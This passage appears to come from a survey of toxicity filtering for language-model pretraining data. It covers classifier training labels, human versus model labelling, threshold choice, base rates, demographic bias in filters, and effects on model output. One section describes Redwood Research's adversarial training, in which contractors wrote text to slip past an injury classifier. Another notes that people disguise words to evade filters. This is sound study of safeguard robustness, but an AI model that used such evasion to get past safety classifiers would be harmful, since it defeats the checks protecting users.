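Developers can avoid much of the labelling by using published datasets, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on public data did poorly on its own traffic, as the first column of the table suggests. Public datasets consist largely of short posts from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while OpenAI's passages were usually much longer and often included instructions with several worked examples. One of its classifiers gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful examples it was trained on were tweets.

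Datasets differ in their categories as well as their text. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective on two test sets. On comments with Jigsaw's "toxic" label, Perspective had the higher average precision, 0.98 against 0.93. On hateful text labelled under OpenAI's taxonomy, OpenAI's classifier scored higher, 0.80 against 0.69. Each classifier outperformed the other on text labelled under rules like its own, so a high score on a public test is weak evidence of how a filter will perform under different definitions.

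OpenAI reduced the mismatch with a technique called domain adversarial training. A second component, the critic, gives each passage a score based on the classifier's internal representation of it, and tries to score public text and OpenAI's traffic as differently as possible. The classifier is trained to minimise

L = Lc + 0.01 × Ld

Lc measures the classifier's labelling errors, and Ld is the gap between the critic's average scores for the two kinds of text. The classifier therefore does best by relying on features that both kinds share. When only public labels were available, this technique raised average precision on self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once OpenAI had 60,000 labelled passages from its own traffic, the gain shrank to 0.011, and precision on hate fell slightly. The technique is useful mainly before a developer has labelled text from its own traffic.

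Web pages pose a further problem because they are long. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter to each sentence in C4, and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged any sentence. By this measure 5.75% of documents were toxic, nearly ten times the share that Welbl and colleagues found with Perspective. Some of the difference may come from classifier errors. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 500, a harmless page of 25 sentences has about a 5% chance of counting as toxic.

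### The reuse of the Jigsaw comments

Despite these problems, developers have repeatedly filtered web text with labels that Jigsaw published in 2017. Each forum comment in the dataset has none, one or several of six tags: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate.

*Dolma*, OLMo's training corpus, used these comments to train both its "hate" and its "NSFW" filter. None of the six tags is specifically for sexual content. The closest is "obscene", which also fits ordinary swearing, so the tags gave the NSFW filter little help in recognising a calmly written sex scene. They also have no equivalent of OpenAI's level 0, which marks acceptable text on a sensitive subject.

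*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, describes a toxicity classifier trained on 320,000 examples from this dataset and a later Jigsaw one. The classifier's developers wanted it to reproduce Perspective's performance, so they compared the two tools' scores on 50,000 web documents. Agreement between the scores doesn't show that either tool labels web pages correctly.

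Newer classifiers also use the Jigsaw labels. OpenAI included half of Jigsaw's training data in its own. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues added 3,000 toxic Jigsaw comments to the training data for a new filter. The labels can also affect experiments meant to have no filter. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) uses Dolma as its "no-filter" baseline, while acknowledging that the corpus has already been through the Jigsaw-trained filter.

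Reusing labels is cheap and spares annotators from reading more abuse. But the developer must accept Jigsaw's categories and the vocabulary of the time, and cannot ask the raters why they tagged a comment as they did.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took the opposite approach and collected a very large number of new labels for one narrow category. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues wanted a language model to continue stories without describing injuries to any of the characters (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). The model generated the next sentence, and a classifier rejected it if it seemed to describe an injury.

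The definition covered any sentence that introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be bad enough to leave a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Labellers also received examples and rulings on borderline cases.

Only 2.4% of ordinary continuations contained an injury. To find more injuries, the researchers used keyword rules instead of active learning. One rule selected sentences that contained "sliced" and a weapon such as a sword, but no food words such as "bread". Sentences chosen by such rules helped raise the share of passages with injuries to 10% in the initial training set of 166,210 passages.

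More than 100 people labelled the passages, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. They had to label ten test passages correctly to show that they understood the task, and Redwood audited some of their later work. Most training passages had only one label. If a labeller was unsure, the researchers treated the passage as injurious. Two people labelled every passage in the main test set and disagreed on only 0.39% of them, a far lower rate than is usual for hate speech. The rate was low partly because injuries were rare and partly because the rule left less room for opinion.

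The classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the test set, or 0.08%. Redwood achieved this by rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.002, which also threw out roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the stories, because the model could generate another sentence, and raters liked the filtered continuations about as much as unfiltered ones. The same threshold would do much more damage to a pretraining corpus, where a rejected document has no replacement.

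The researchers also trained the classifier on passages that contractors had written to fool it. This made it harder to fool in similar ways, but it still missed two or three injuries on ordinary text, as before. In a retrospective published that September, Redwood Research wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Failures still turned up in random samples, and people who looked for serious ones could still find them. Redwood also called its first announcement "too positive". Even with a narrow definition and well over 100,000 labels, the classifier was very reliable on ordinary text but not on text designed to get past it.

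### Labels from language models

Since then, many developers have had language models do most of the labelling, while people write the definitions and label a small test set. Developers can then use the model's labels to train a classifier small enough to run on a whole corpus.

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft first gave GPT-4o a deliberately broad prompt to pick out pages that might be harmful, and it found about 50,000 in a million random web pages. Two experts then labelled 491 pages, drawn from these and some unrelated pages. The team revised a second, more exact prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' reasonably well, with an F1 of 0.83 for toxic pages. They used this prompt to have GPT-4o label 3 million pages, and used 258,000 of those to train and test a small classifier called HarmFormer.

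This saved a great deal of reading. At 250 pages per nine-hour shift, people would need 12,000 shifts to label 3 million pages. That would cost $1.35 million at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. A developer who changes a definition can also edit the prompt and run it again, instead of retraining annotators and paying for new labels.

A prompt that works for one model may fail with another. When Mendu and colleagues tried their prompt on other models, F1 fell to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B. A developer who switches models therefore has to check the new one against human labels.

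GPT-4o labelled the test set on which HarmFormer scored an F1 of 0.85, slightly higher than GPT-4o's score. HarmFormer's score therefore measures how closely it reproduces GPT-4o's labels, including the mistakes on news reports of hateful statements. On passages labelled under OpenAI's taxonomy, GPT-4o with the prompt scored 0.80 and HarmFormer 0.73.

Maini and colleagues also tested their filter against a model's labels. They call its 10,000 training examples both "GPT-4 labeled" and "expert-annotated", but they describe GPT-4o-mini assigning the scores. They compared some models with human reviewers and found that small Llama models often gave harmless pages a high risk score. One article about a student's motorised sunglasses jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation. A small Llama model rated it 4 out of 5, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation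 exposure".

The developers of Apertus, a language model trained on the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland, used human labels to choose their classifier. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), volunteers labelled a representative sample of the post-training data, and the developers tested several classifiers against those labels. They then used the one that performed best, based on Qwen3-32B, to label the complete dataset.

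### Model labels compared with human ones

In the most direct comparison, Hakimi and colleagues trained the same four small classifiers separately on human labels and on labels from GPT-5.2. They tested every classifier on comments that at least three people had labelled. Each score below is the average of the F1 for hostile comments and the F1 for the rest.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
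|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, three of the four classifiers performed similarly whether trained on human or GPT-5.2 labels. GPT-5.2's main advantage was price. Its labels cost about a tenth of a cent each, compared with about 8 cents for a human label, so the researchers could afford to have it label the entire pool. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on this larger set than on the human labels.

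However, each human label came from a single crowd worker, and the workers agreed only moderately with one another (alpha was 0.43 on the comments that three of them labelled in the main round). Labels from trained annotators might have produced a better classifier. The comments were also short, with a median of 14 words, so the result may not hold for web pages.

The wording of the task affected how both people and models labelled comments. In a pilot with one general question about hostility, human annotators agreed poorly (kappa = 0.175). Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With the single question, the share of comments about welfare and economic competition that GPT-5.2 flagged was 29 percentage points higher than the share people flagged.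 With two questions, the gap fell to under one point. For comments about border control, however, the gap was still 49 points, apparently because GPT-5.2 labelled criticism of policy as hostility.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels made between 2% and 14% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. Confident mistakes are harder to find for a developer who sends only uncertain cases to people, and active learning that selects passages scoring near 0.5 would miss them too.

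*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched 86.4% of existing human labels for hate. In 748 of the 1,066 mismatches, the model labelled a text hateful when people had not. A filter trained on the model's labels would probably remove more harmless text than one trained on the human labels.

A more expensive model can agree less with human judgement than a cheaper one. In the election study by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost the most of six models, at $8.97 per 1,000 posts, and agreed least with the crowd workers' majority on hate speech (kappa 0.28). GPT-4o cost $1.43 and agreed most (0.46). One crowd worker would have cost about $130. Majority votes among three models averaged 0.43, so combining models did not generally beat the best single model.

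New human labels can still bring a small improvement. A classifier's F1 rose from 0.800 with a safety dataset's original labels to 0.811 with the new labels in *Paved with True Intents*, and to 0.822 when annotators also described what the user was trying to do.

### Human choices that remain

When a model does the labelling, people read fewer passages, but they still choose the categories, the examples in the prompt and the test set. If Microsoft's two experts shared a misunderstanding, the researchers would have adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o's labels reproduced it, and it would then have affected the labels on 3 million pages. A single model also tends to repeat the same mistake, which does more damage than the scattered mistakes of a large group of annotators.

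A developer can have people check some of the model's labels. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels discussions between programmers, a second model, trained on human labels, estimates which of those labels are wrong, and people make the final decision on the ones it flags. This uses people's time well, but as with active learning, nobody reviews the mistakes that the model fails to flag. Having people also label a small random sample of the remaining discussions would help estimate how common those mistakes are.

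## Setting the threshold: what the filter misses and what it removes by mistake

At any threshold, the filter leaves some harmful pages in the corpus and removes some harmless ones. The number of each depends on the classifier's quality and on how much harmful text the corpus contains.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has a million pages, of which 3%, or 30,000, are toxic. A filter with a recall of 0.81 removes 24,300 of them and misses 5,700. It also wrongly flags some of the 970,000 harmless pages, and the share it flags is its false positive rate.

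| False positive rate | Toxic pages removed | Toxic pages missed | Harmless pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24,300 | 5,700 | 9,700 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 24,300 | 5,700 | 970 | 96% |

There are 32 harmless pages for every toxic one, so even at a false positive rate of 1%, more than a quarter of the pages the filter removes are harmless. Moving from the first row to the second without losing recall requires a better classifier.

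In general, if r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Either filter would reduce the toxic share of the corpus from 3% to about 0.6%. In a corpus of ten billion documents, the first filter would miss 57 million toxic ones and remove 97 million harmless ones.

Losing 97 million harmless documents out of ten billion matters mainly because the losses are not random. Filters make most of their mistakes on text that resembles toxic text, such as sex education, war reporting and writing by or about people who are often the targets of abuse. A filter that removes 1% of harmless pages overall may remove a much larger share of such pages.

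### How much web text is toxic

The figures in the example are close to real ones. Mendu and colleagues, whose scheme separates pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it, used GPT-4o to estimate the share of toxic pages in three web corpora. The estimates were 2.1% for C4, 3.9% for FineWeb and 4.1% for Common Crawl. HarmFormer, the small classifier they trained on GPT-4o's labels, had an overall recall of 0.81.

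These totals also include misinformation, illegal activities and self-harm. Toxic pages about hate, violence or sex make up at most 0.8% of C4, 1.2% of FineWeb and 2.4% of Common Crawl. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, and if it wrongly labelled 0.5% of C4's harmless pages as toxic, those pages would make up nearly a quarter of all the C4 pages it labelled toxic.

Estimates for C4 vary widely with the method.

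| Method | Share of C4's documents counted as toxic |
|---|---|
| List of toxic words | 0.01% |
| Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o, five types of harm | 2.1% |
| Classifier that flags at least one sentence | 5.75% |

The first and last figures come from *What's In My Big Data?*, which attributes the very low first figure to the word list C4's developers had already used.

Estimates for other kinds of text also differ. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that 3.39% of the sentences in BabyLM, a small research corpus, are toxic or hateful. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had people label 240,000 posts drawn at random from all Twitter posts on one day in 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful, with a range from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. A developer who needs a base rate should therefore measure it on the corpus to be filtered, using the filter's definitions.

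### Why precision on a test set does not carry over

Researchers usually add harmful text to their test sets because a random sample would contain too little to measure recall. This makes precision look much better than it will be on the web. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, found that 0.16% of real posts were hateful, compared with 31% in English hate speech datasets. The table shows how the filter with a recall of 0.81 and a false positive rate of 1% would perform at different base rates.

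| Text | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced test set | 50% | 99% |
| English hate speech datasets | 31% | 97% |
| The million pages above | 3% | 71% |
| C4, hate, violence and sex only | 0.8% | 40% |
| Hate on Nigerian Twitter | 0.16% | 11% |

Mendu and colleagues report that the Perspective tool had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.55 on OpenAI's public moderation test set, which has 522 toxic passages and 1,158 harmless ones. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 63 of the harmless passages, or 5.4%. With the same error rates on a corpus that was 3% toxic, its precision would fall to 0.24.

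That is probably too pessimistic. Many of the harmless passages in a moderation test set are likely to resemble harmful text, while a real corpus is full of recipes, product pages and football reports that no reasonable filter would flag. The filter's precision on the corpus could be anywhere between the two figures, and only a test on the corpus itself can show where.

HarmFormer's published precision of 0.88 has the same problem. Mendu and colleagues discarded most of the safe pages to balance the training and test data, so HarmFormer's precision on an unaltered corpus would probably be lower. They don't report how many toxic pages the test set contains, so readers can't calculate how much lower.

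Tonneau and colleagues measured the drop by running the same models on academic datasets and on their random sample of Twitter posts. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short artificial sentences that test known weaknesses, 40% on the academic datasets, and 9.4% on the Twitter sample. The Twitter score is lower partly because hate is rarer there, which reduces average precision even for random guessing. The models still scored about 13 times what guessing would achieve on that sample. But even the best model for each language or country never had both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold.

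A developer can measure precision on the real corpus with fairly little work by having people read a random sample of the removed pages. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports such a check on 1,000 removed documents in English and 1,000 in French. The researchers found toxic content in 568 documents. The paper doesn't make clear whether that is the total or the number in each language, so precision was either 28% or 57%.

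Recall takes much more labelling to measure because the missed pages are scattered among those the filter kept. In the worked example, 5,700 toxic pages remain among about 966,000. Annotators who read 1,000 of the kept pages at random would find only about six toxic ones on average, too few for a reliable estimate.

### How developers have chosen thresholds

Two filters can have the same F1 score but differ in how much toxic text they miss and how much harmless text they flag. Mendu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.66 on OpenAI's test set for both Perspective and Llama Guard, Meta's output filter. Perspective found about 287 of the 522 toxic passages and wrongly flagged about 63 harmless ones. Llama Guard found about 423 and wrongly flagged about 332. F1 alone is a poor basis for choosing between them, because a developer who wants to keep as much text as possible would prefer Perspective,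 while one who wants to remove as much toxic text as possible would prefer Llama Guard.

Developers can tolerate more wrong flags when filtering training data than when moderating a website, where each wrong flag silences somebody. Welbl and colleagues removed documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, although they consider 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderation. The lowest threshold removed more than three quarters of C4, and most of the removed text was probably harmless. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes tests of five higher thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3.

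*Dolma* compares two thresholds for its classifiers. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on tests, but *Dolma* uses 0.4 because the dataset needed at least two trillion tokens and the other filters were already removing a lot of different text.

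Lowering Dolma's threshold a thousandfold removed only about five times as much text, because most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1. When scores cluster this way, moving the threshold within the middle of the range has little effect. The choice matters most near the ends, where there are many sentences and the differences between their scores may mean little.

A developer can remove a fixed share of pages instead of setting a cutoff score. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the Swiss language model of that name, describes removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. The developers had trained the classifiers on data that was half toxic, so the scores probably overstated the chance that an ordinary page was toxic. Removing a fixed share avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

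However, the share of pages removed is fixed, however much toxic text a language contains. If 1% of the pages in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of the pages removed will be harmless. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic pages will remain. Apertus's developers could have avoided this by having people label a sample in each language, but they would have needed annotators for all nine languages.

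### Why HarmFormer finds pornography more easily than hate

HarmFormer's recall is 0.81 overall but varies widely between types of harm. The table shows its results alongside two figures calculated from GPT-4o's labels on three million web pages. Mendu and colleagues drew HarmFormer's training data from these pages.

| Harm | Toxic pages in the three million | Pages of discussion per toxic page | Precision | Recall |
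|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 36,000 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 29,000 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 24,000 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ideological harm | 13,000 | 3.4 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 8,000 | 9.4 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

HarmFormer was twice as likely to detect a toxic sexual page as one promoting hate or violence. It had more than four times as many sexual pages to learn from, and few harmless pages resembled them. Pornography has a vocabulary that clinics and schools rarely use, so the words alone are usually enough to identify it.

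Hateful and violent text is harder to filter because news reports often repeat the hateful statements they cover. To avoid flagging these reports, a classifier has to detect the writer's intent, which may show only once in the text or not at all.

Across the five types, recall falls as toxic examples become rarer and as harmless discussion becomes more common. The two change together, so these figures can't show which matters more. Labelling more pages would help if the main problem is a lack of examples, but it would help less if the main problem is that intent is hard to recognise.

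HarmFormer also inherited some of GPT-4o's tendency to miss harmful text. GPT-4o's recall against the experts' labels was 0.61 for hate and violence and 0.87 for sexual content, so HarmFormer's recall against those labels may be even lower than 0.44.

Because of this gap, filtering changes the mix of toxic text as well as the amount. A million C4 pages include roughly 5,000 toxic sexual pages and 3,000 that promote hate or violence. At HarmFormer's recall, about 600 of the sexual pages and 1,680 of the hateful or violent ones would remain, so the second group would go from being the smaller to nearly three times the size of the first. The filter might remove some of these remaining pages for another reason, for example if a hateful page also spreads a conspiracy theory.

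A developer could narrow the gap by setting a lower threshold for hate and violence than for sexual content. This would raise recall, but precision for hate and violence is already only 0.59, and many of the extra pages removed would be journalism and history.

### Other text that filters miss

People who expect a filter often disguise words by replacing letters with digits or putting spaces between them. Markov and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2022 classifier did not handle typing errors and deliberate disguises well. They planned to add altered spellings to the training data. This should help with familiar tricks, but people can invent new ones faster than a developer can collect and label them.

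Implied hate poses the opposite problem, because every word may be ordinary. Markov and colleagues tested what their classifier relied on by deleting parts of a passage for as long as its score stayed above 0.8. On average, they could cut a passage from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the classifier was mostly responding to the right words. It would have much less evidence to use in a passage that only insinuated contempt.

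C4's filter relies on words alone. Mendu and colleagues found that much of the toxic sexual content left in C4 and FineWeb was material such as racy descriptions of people, which is subtler than pornography.

Some misses come from different definitions of hate. Tonneau and colleagues found that in 10 of their 12 samples, political hate was overrepresented among the posts that models missed. They count "Greens are vermin", from the German sample, as hate. OpenAI's list of protected characteristics doesn't include political views, so a classifier trained on it would be right to give that sentence a low score for hate.

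Other languages get less attention than English. Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested OpenAI's classifier on non-English text, which made up only about 5% of its training samples. The Apertus developers did not filter web text for toxicity in most of the 1,811 languages in their multilingual corpus.

In the Twitter samples, the best models had an average precision of 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English scored only 10.1%, slightly below Arabic, despite having far more labelled data. Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance. Models did better where the groups that researchers had studied matched the groups people attacked (correlation 0.76). The figures for individual languages and countries are rough because each sample contained only 31 to 430 hateful posts.

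Long documents are difficult to filter because many classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once. HarmFormer processes up to 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, so it could miss a threat near the end of a long story. Mendu and colleagues found that doubling the limit from 512 tokens raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.85. When they tested Perspective on web pages, they instead split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. This covers the whole page, but each additional piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

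Dolma's developers reduced this risk by removing individual sentences instead of whole documents. A mistake then removes only one sentence, although the remaining text may no longer make sense.

### C4's word list

Researchers first documented large-scale over-removal in C4. Its developers removed every page containing any word on a list originally meant to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine. The list includes "sex", so a single use of that word was enough to remove a page. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter to see what it had removed.

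The list removed about 30 million documents, or 8% of the total, but these contained 21% of the text. On average, they were more than three times as long as the remaining documents, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% may have contained sexual passages and been removed correctly, but the filter was meant for obscene text and clearly removed a lot of other material too.

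The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic groups. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of these, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships.

The list also affected some dialects more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each document to the English dialect it most resembled.

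| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The model had learned these varieties from tweets, so it may have misclassified longer web pages, for example by assigning informal pornographic text to the wrong group. Still, a sevenfold difference is large, and there was little text in these varieties to begin with. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents counted as African American English and 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web corpora.

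Word lists have caused similar problems in other languages. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a corpus covering more than 400 languages, reports that toxic word lists flagged more than 3% of documents in 40 languages. In Chinese and Korean, this removed a lot of pornography. In most of the others, the lists matched harmless words spelled like toxic ones. They also flagged text from the Qur'an in languages such as Indonesian and Urdu, because the lists included words such as "mercy" and "purity". The developers concluded that the lists were unusable in most cases.

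### Sentences that name women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether newer filters also remove more text about some people than others. They took five samples of about 103,000 web documents each and identified the people named in them who have entries in Wikidata, a public database. They counted how many mentions of these people each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

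| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Nearly every filter removed women's names more often than men's. The difference was largest for profanity-check, which removed Western women's names about four times as often as Western men's. There was almost no difference for Perspective, which removed very little.

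Part of the difference comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose names the filters removed, although it was not among the five most common before filtering. The developer may have intended to remove sentences about pornographic actors. But "model" was also among the most common occupations of the post-colonial women whose names were removed, and there is no obvious reason to remove sentences about models.

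The effect on the corpus as a whole is small. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and would make up 21.2% after C4's word list, the filter with the largest effect. Most of the imbalance therefore existed before filtering. The filters could still have a large effect on a narrower subject, such as women's sexual health, but these figures don't measure that.

### The 2026 audit

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published a broader audit of four pretraining filters and three output filters. The pretraining filters were C4's word list, a separate list of slurs, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The output filters were Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a classifier from an academic safety benchmark.

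The researchers ran all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a person's origin. At least one of the four pretraining filters flagged 72,659 of the sentences, and another 257,210 from the same documents passed all four.

The two linguistics students who read 500 of these sentences would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the pretraining filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the output filters. Their most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information (76 sentences) or expressed a political view (54). Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence describing how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it. One student objected that removing it would deprive people with the condition of health information.

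The sample was weighted towards sentences on which the systems disagreed, and every sentence mentioned gender or origin, so the 88.5% is not an estimate of how often these filters are wrong on the web. Two students also can't represent the range of views about what is harmful. Even so, being wrong about nearly nine in ten flagged sentences in any sizeable sample is a poor result, and a developer would want to investigate it before using these filters.

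The audit also compared how often each system flagged mentions of different groups.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
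| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

C4's word list and all three output filters flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to nearly 2 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Dolma's classifier and the list of slurs flagged them slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. Among pretraining filters, the higher rates therefore come from one old word list rather than from the classifiers trained on human labels. Dolma's classifier did, however, flag 50.9% of mentions of people questioning their gender, compared with 23.5% of mentions of men.

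Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged, so they don't show how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about one of these groups. The four pretraining filters' rates for each group should also add up to at least 100%, but the published rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the differences between groups.

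A higher rate also doesn't prove the extra flags were wrong. The word list contains mostly sexual terms, so the 99.3% rate for Central Americans suggests that many of those sentences came from pornography or advertisements for sex. The audit doesn't report how many sentences about each group were harmful. To separate bias from correct removal, people would need to label enough sentences about each group to compare the filters' false positive rates.

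The audit also found possible misses. Of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four pretraining filters, MD-Judge classified 2,948 (1.1%) as toxic or as harmful portrayals of a group. People did not check all of these, and the students would have kept most of what the output filters flagged in their sample, so an unknown number of the 2,948 are real misses.

Most of Llama Guard's flags on the same sentences were for intellectual property or privacy, which the pretraining filters were never meant to detect. These flags reflect the different purposes of the two kinds of filter, not errors by either one.

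### Ways to reduce both kinds of error

Labels that separate a page's subject from its intent can reduce over-removal. HarmFormer's results suggest that they work well for sexual content and much less well for hate. They are still an improvement on a word list, which cannot make that distinction.

A developer who keeps a word list can narrow it. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes how contributors adapted a list for their own languages to catch pornographic spam. They left out general words about sexuality and preferred missing some spam to removing good pages. The filter removed a page only if listed words made up a large enough share of it, so a single use of "sex" in a long article would not be enough to remove it.

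Balanced training examples, such as OpenAI's templates about people and objects, also reduce the bias, but Markov and colleagues could not remove it completely. The classifier might still give a higher hate score to text containing "gay" and a higher sexual score to text containing "her". Template sentences are short and simple, so they cover only some of the ways people are mentioned on the web.

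The Twitter results also suggest choosing examples to match the kinds of abuse people post. A developer who already has plenty of labelled racist abuse may gain more from a few hundred examples of political or sexist abuse than from another large batch of racist abuse.

Human review works better than an automatic decision but takes a lot of reading. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that if moderators reviewed the 10% of posts with the highest scores, they would find 70% to 90% of the hateful posts in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. If they reviewed the top 1%, they would usually find 20% to 40%. Ten percent of C4 is about 37 million documents. A team of 36 people, each reading 200 documents a day, would need about 20 years to review them.

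Reviewing only borderline scores takes less work, especially when most scores are close to 0 or 1, as they were for Dolma. But as with active learning, reviewers would miss the classifier's confident mistakes unless the developer also gave them some pages from both ends of the range.

For a pretraining corpus, annotators should probably spend their time testing thresholds rather than judging individual pages. They could read a few hundred removed pages for each category and each group the developer is concerned about. If too many of those pages were harmless, the developer could change the threshold or retrain the classifier. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing how often a word list flags text about different groups, and consulting members of those groups about how a corpus represents them. Published rates would let other developers see whether a filter flags some groups more than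 others before they reuse it.

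## What filtering does to a base model's output and abilities

To measure how a filter changes a model, researchers train the same model several times on differently filtered text, then compare what the resulting models write and how well they perform on tests. These experiments are expensive, and the two best-known sets used models of about 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those in current products.

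### Measuring toxic output

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) introduced the test that most of this research uses. Its 100,000 prompts are the first halves of sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with a quarter of the sentences taken from each of four bands of Perspective scores. For each prompt, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores them. The main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

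| Model | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, in Wikipedia mode | 82% | 44% |

These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts. If all harmless prompts were equally risky, GPT-2 would reach 48% with only 2.6% of its continuations toxic. The actual share must be somewhat higher because prompts vary in risk.

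More than a third of the "harmless" prompts must be the beginnings of toxic sentences, because half of the 100,000 sentences scored 0.5 or more as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did. These openings can lead to an insult without containing one. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five models produced a continuation scoring at least 0.9. These prompts tended to be toxic themselves, or to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of".

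According to Gehman and colleagues' account of their set-up, the model in the last row of the table was the ordinary CTRL model with a code that makes it write in the style of Wikipedia, so it had also learned from other web text. Their description of it as trained on just Wikipedia, which would make its 44% remarkable, is therefore misleading.

A more direct test of the effect of training text was to train GPT-2 further on documents that Perspective had scored. The figure for harmless prompts was 48% before this training, 23% after training on non-toxic documents, and 77% after training on toxic ones. Blocking a list of offensive words in the original model's output only reduced it to 43%.

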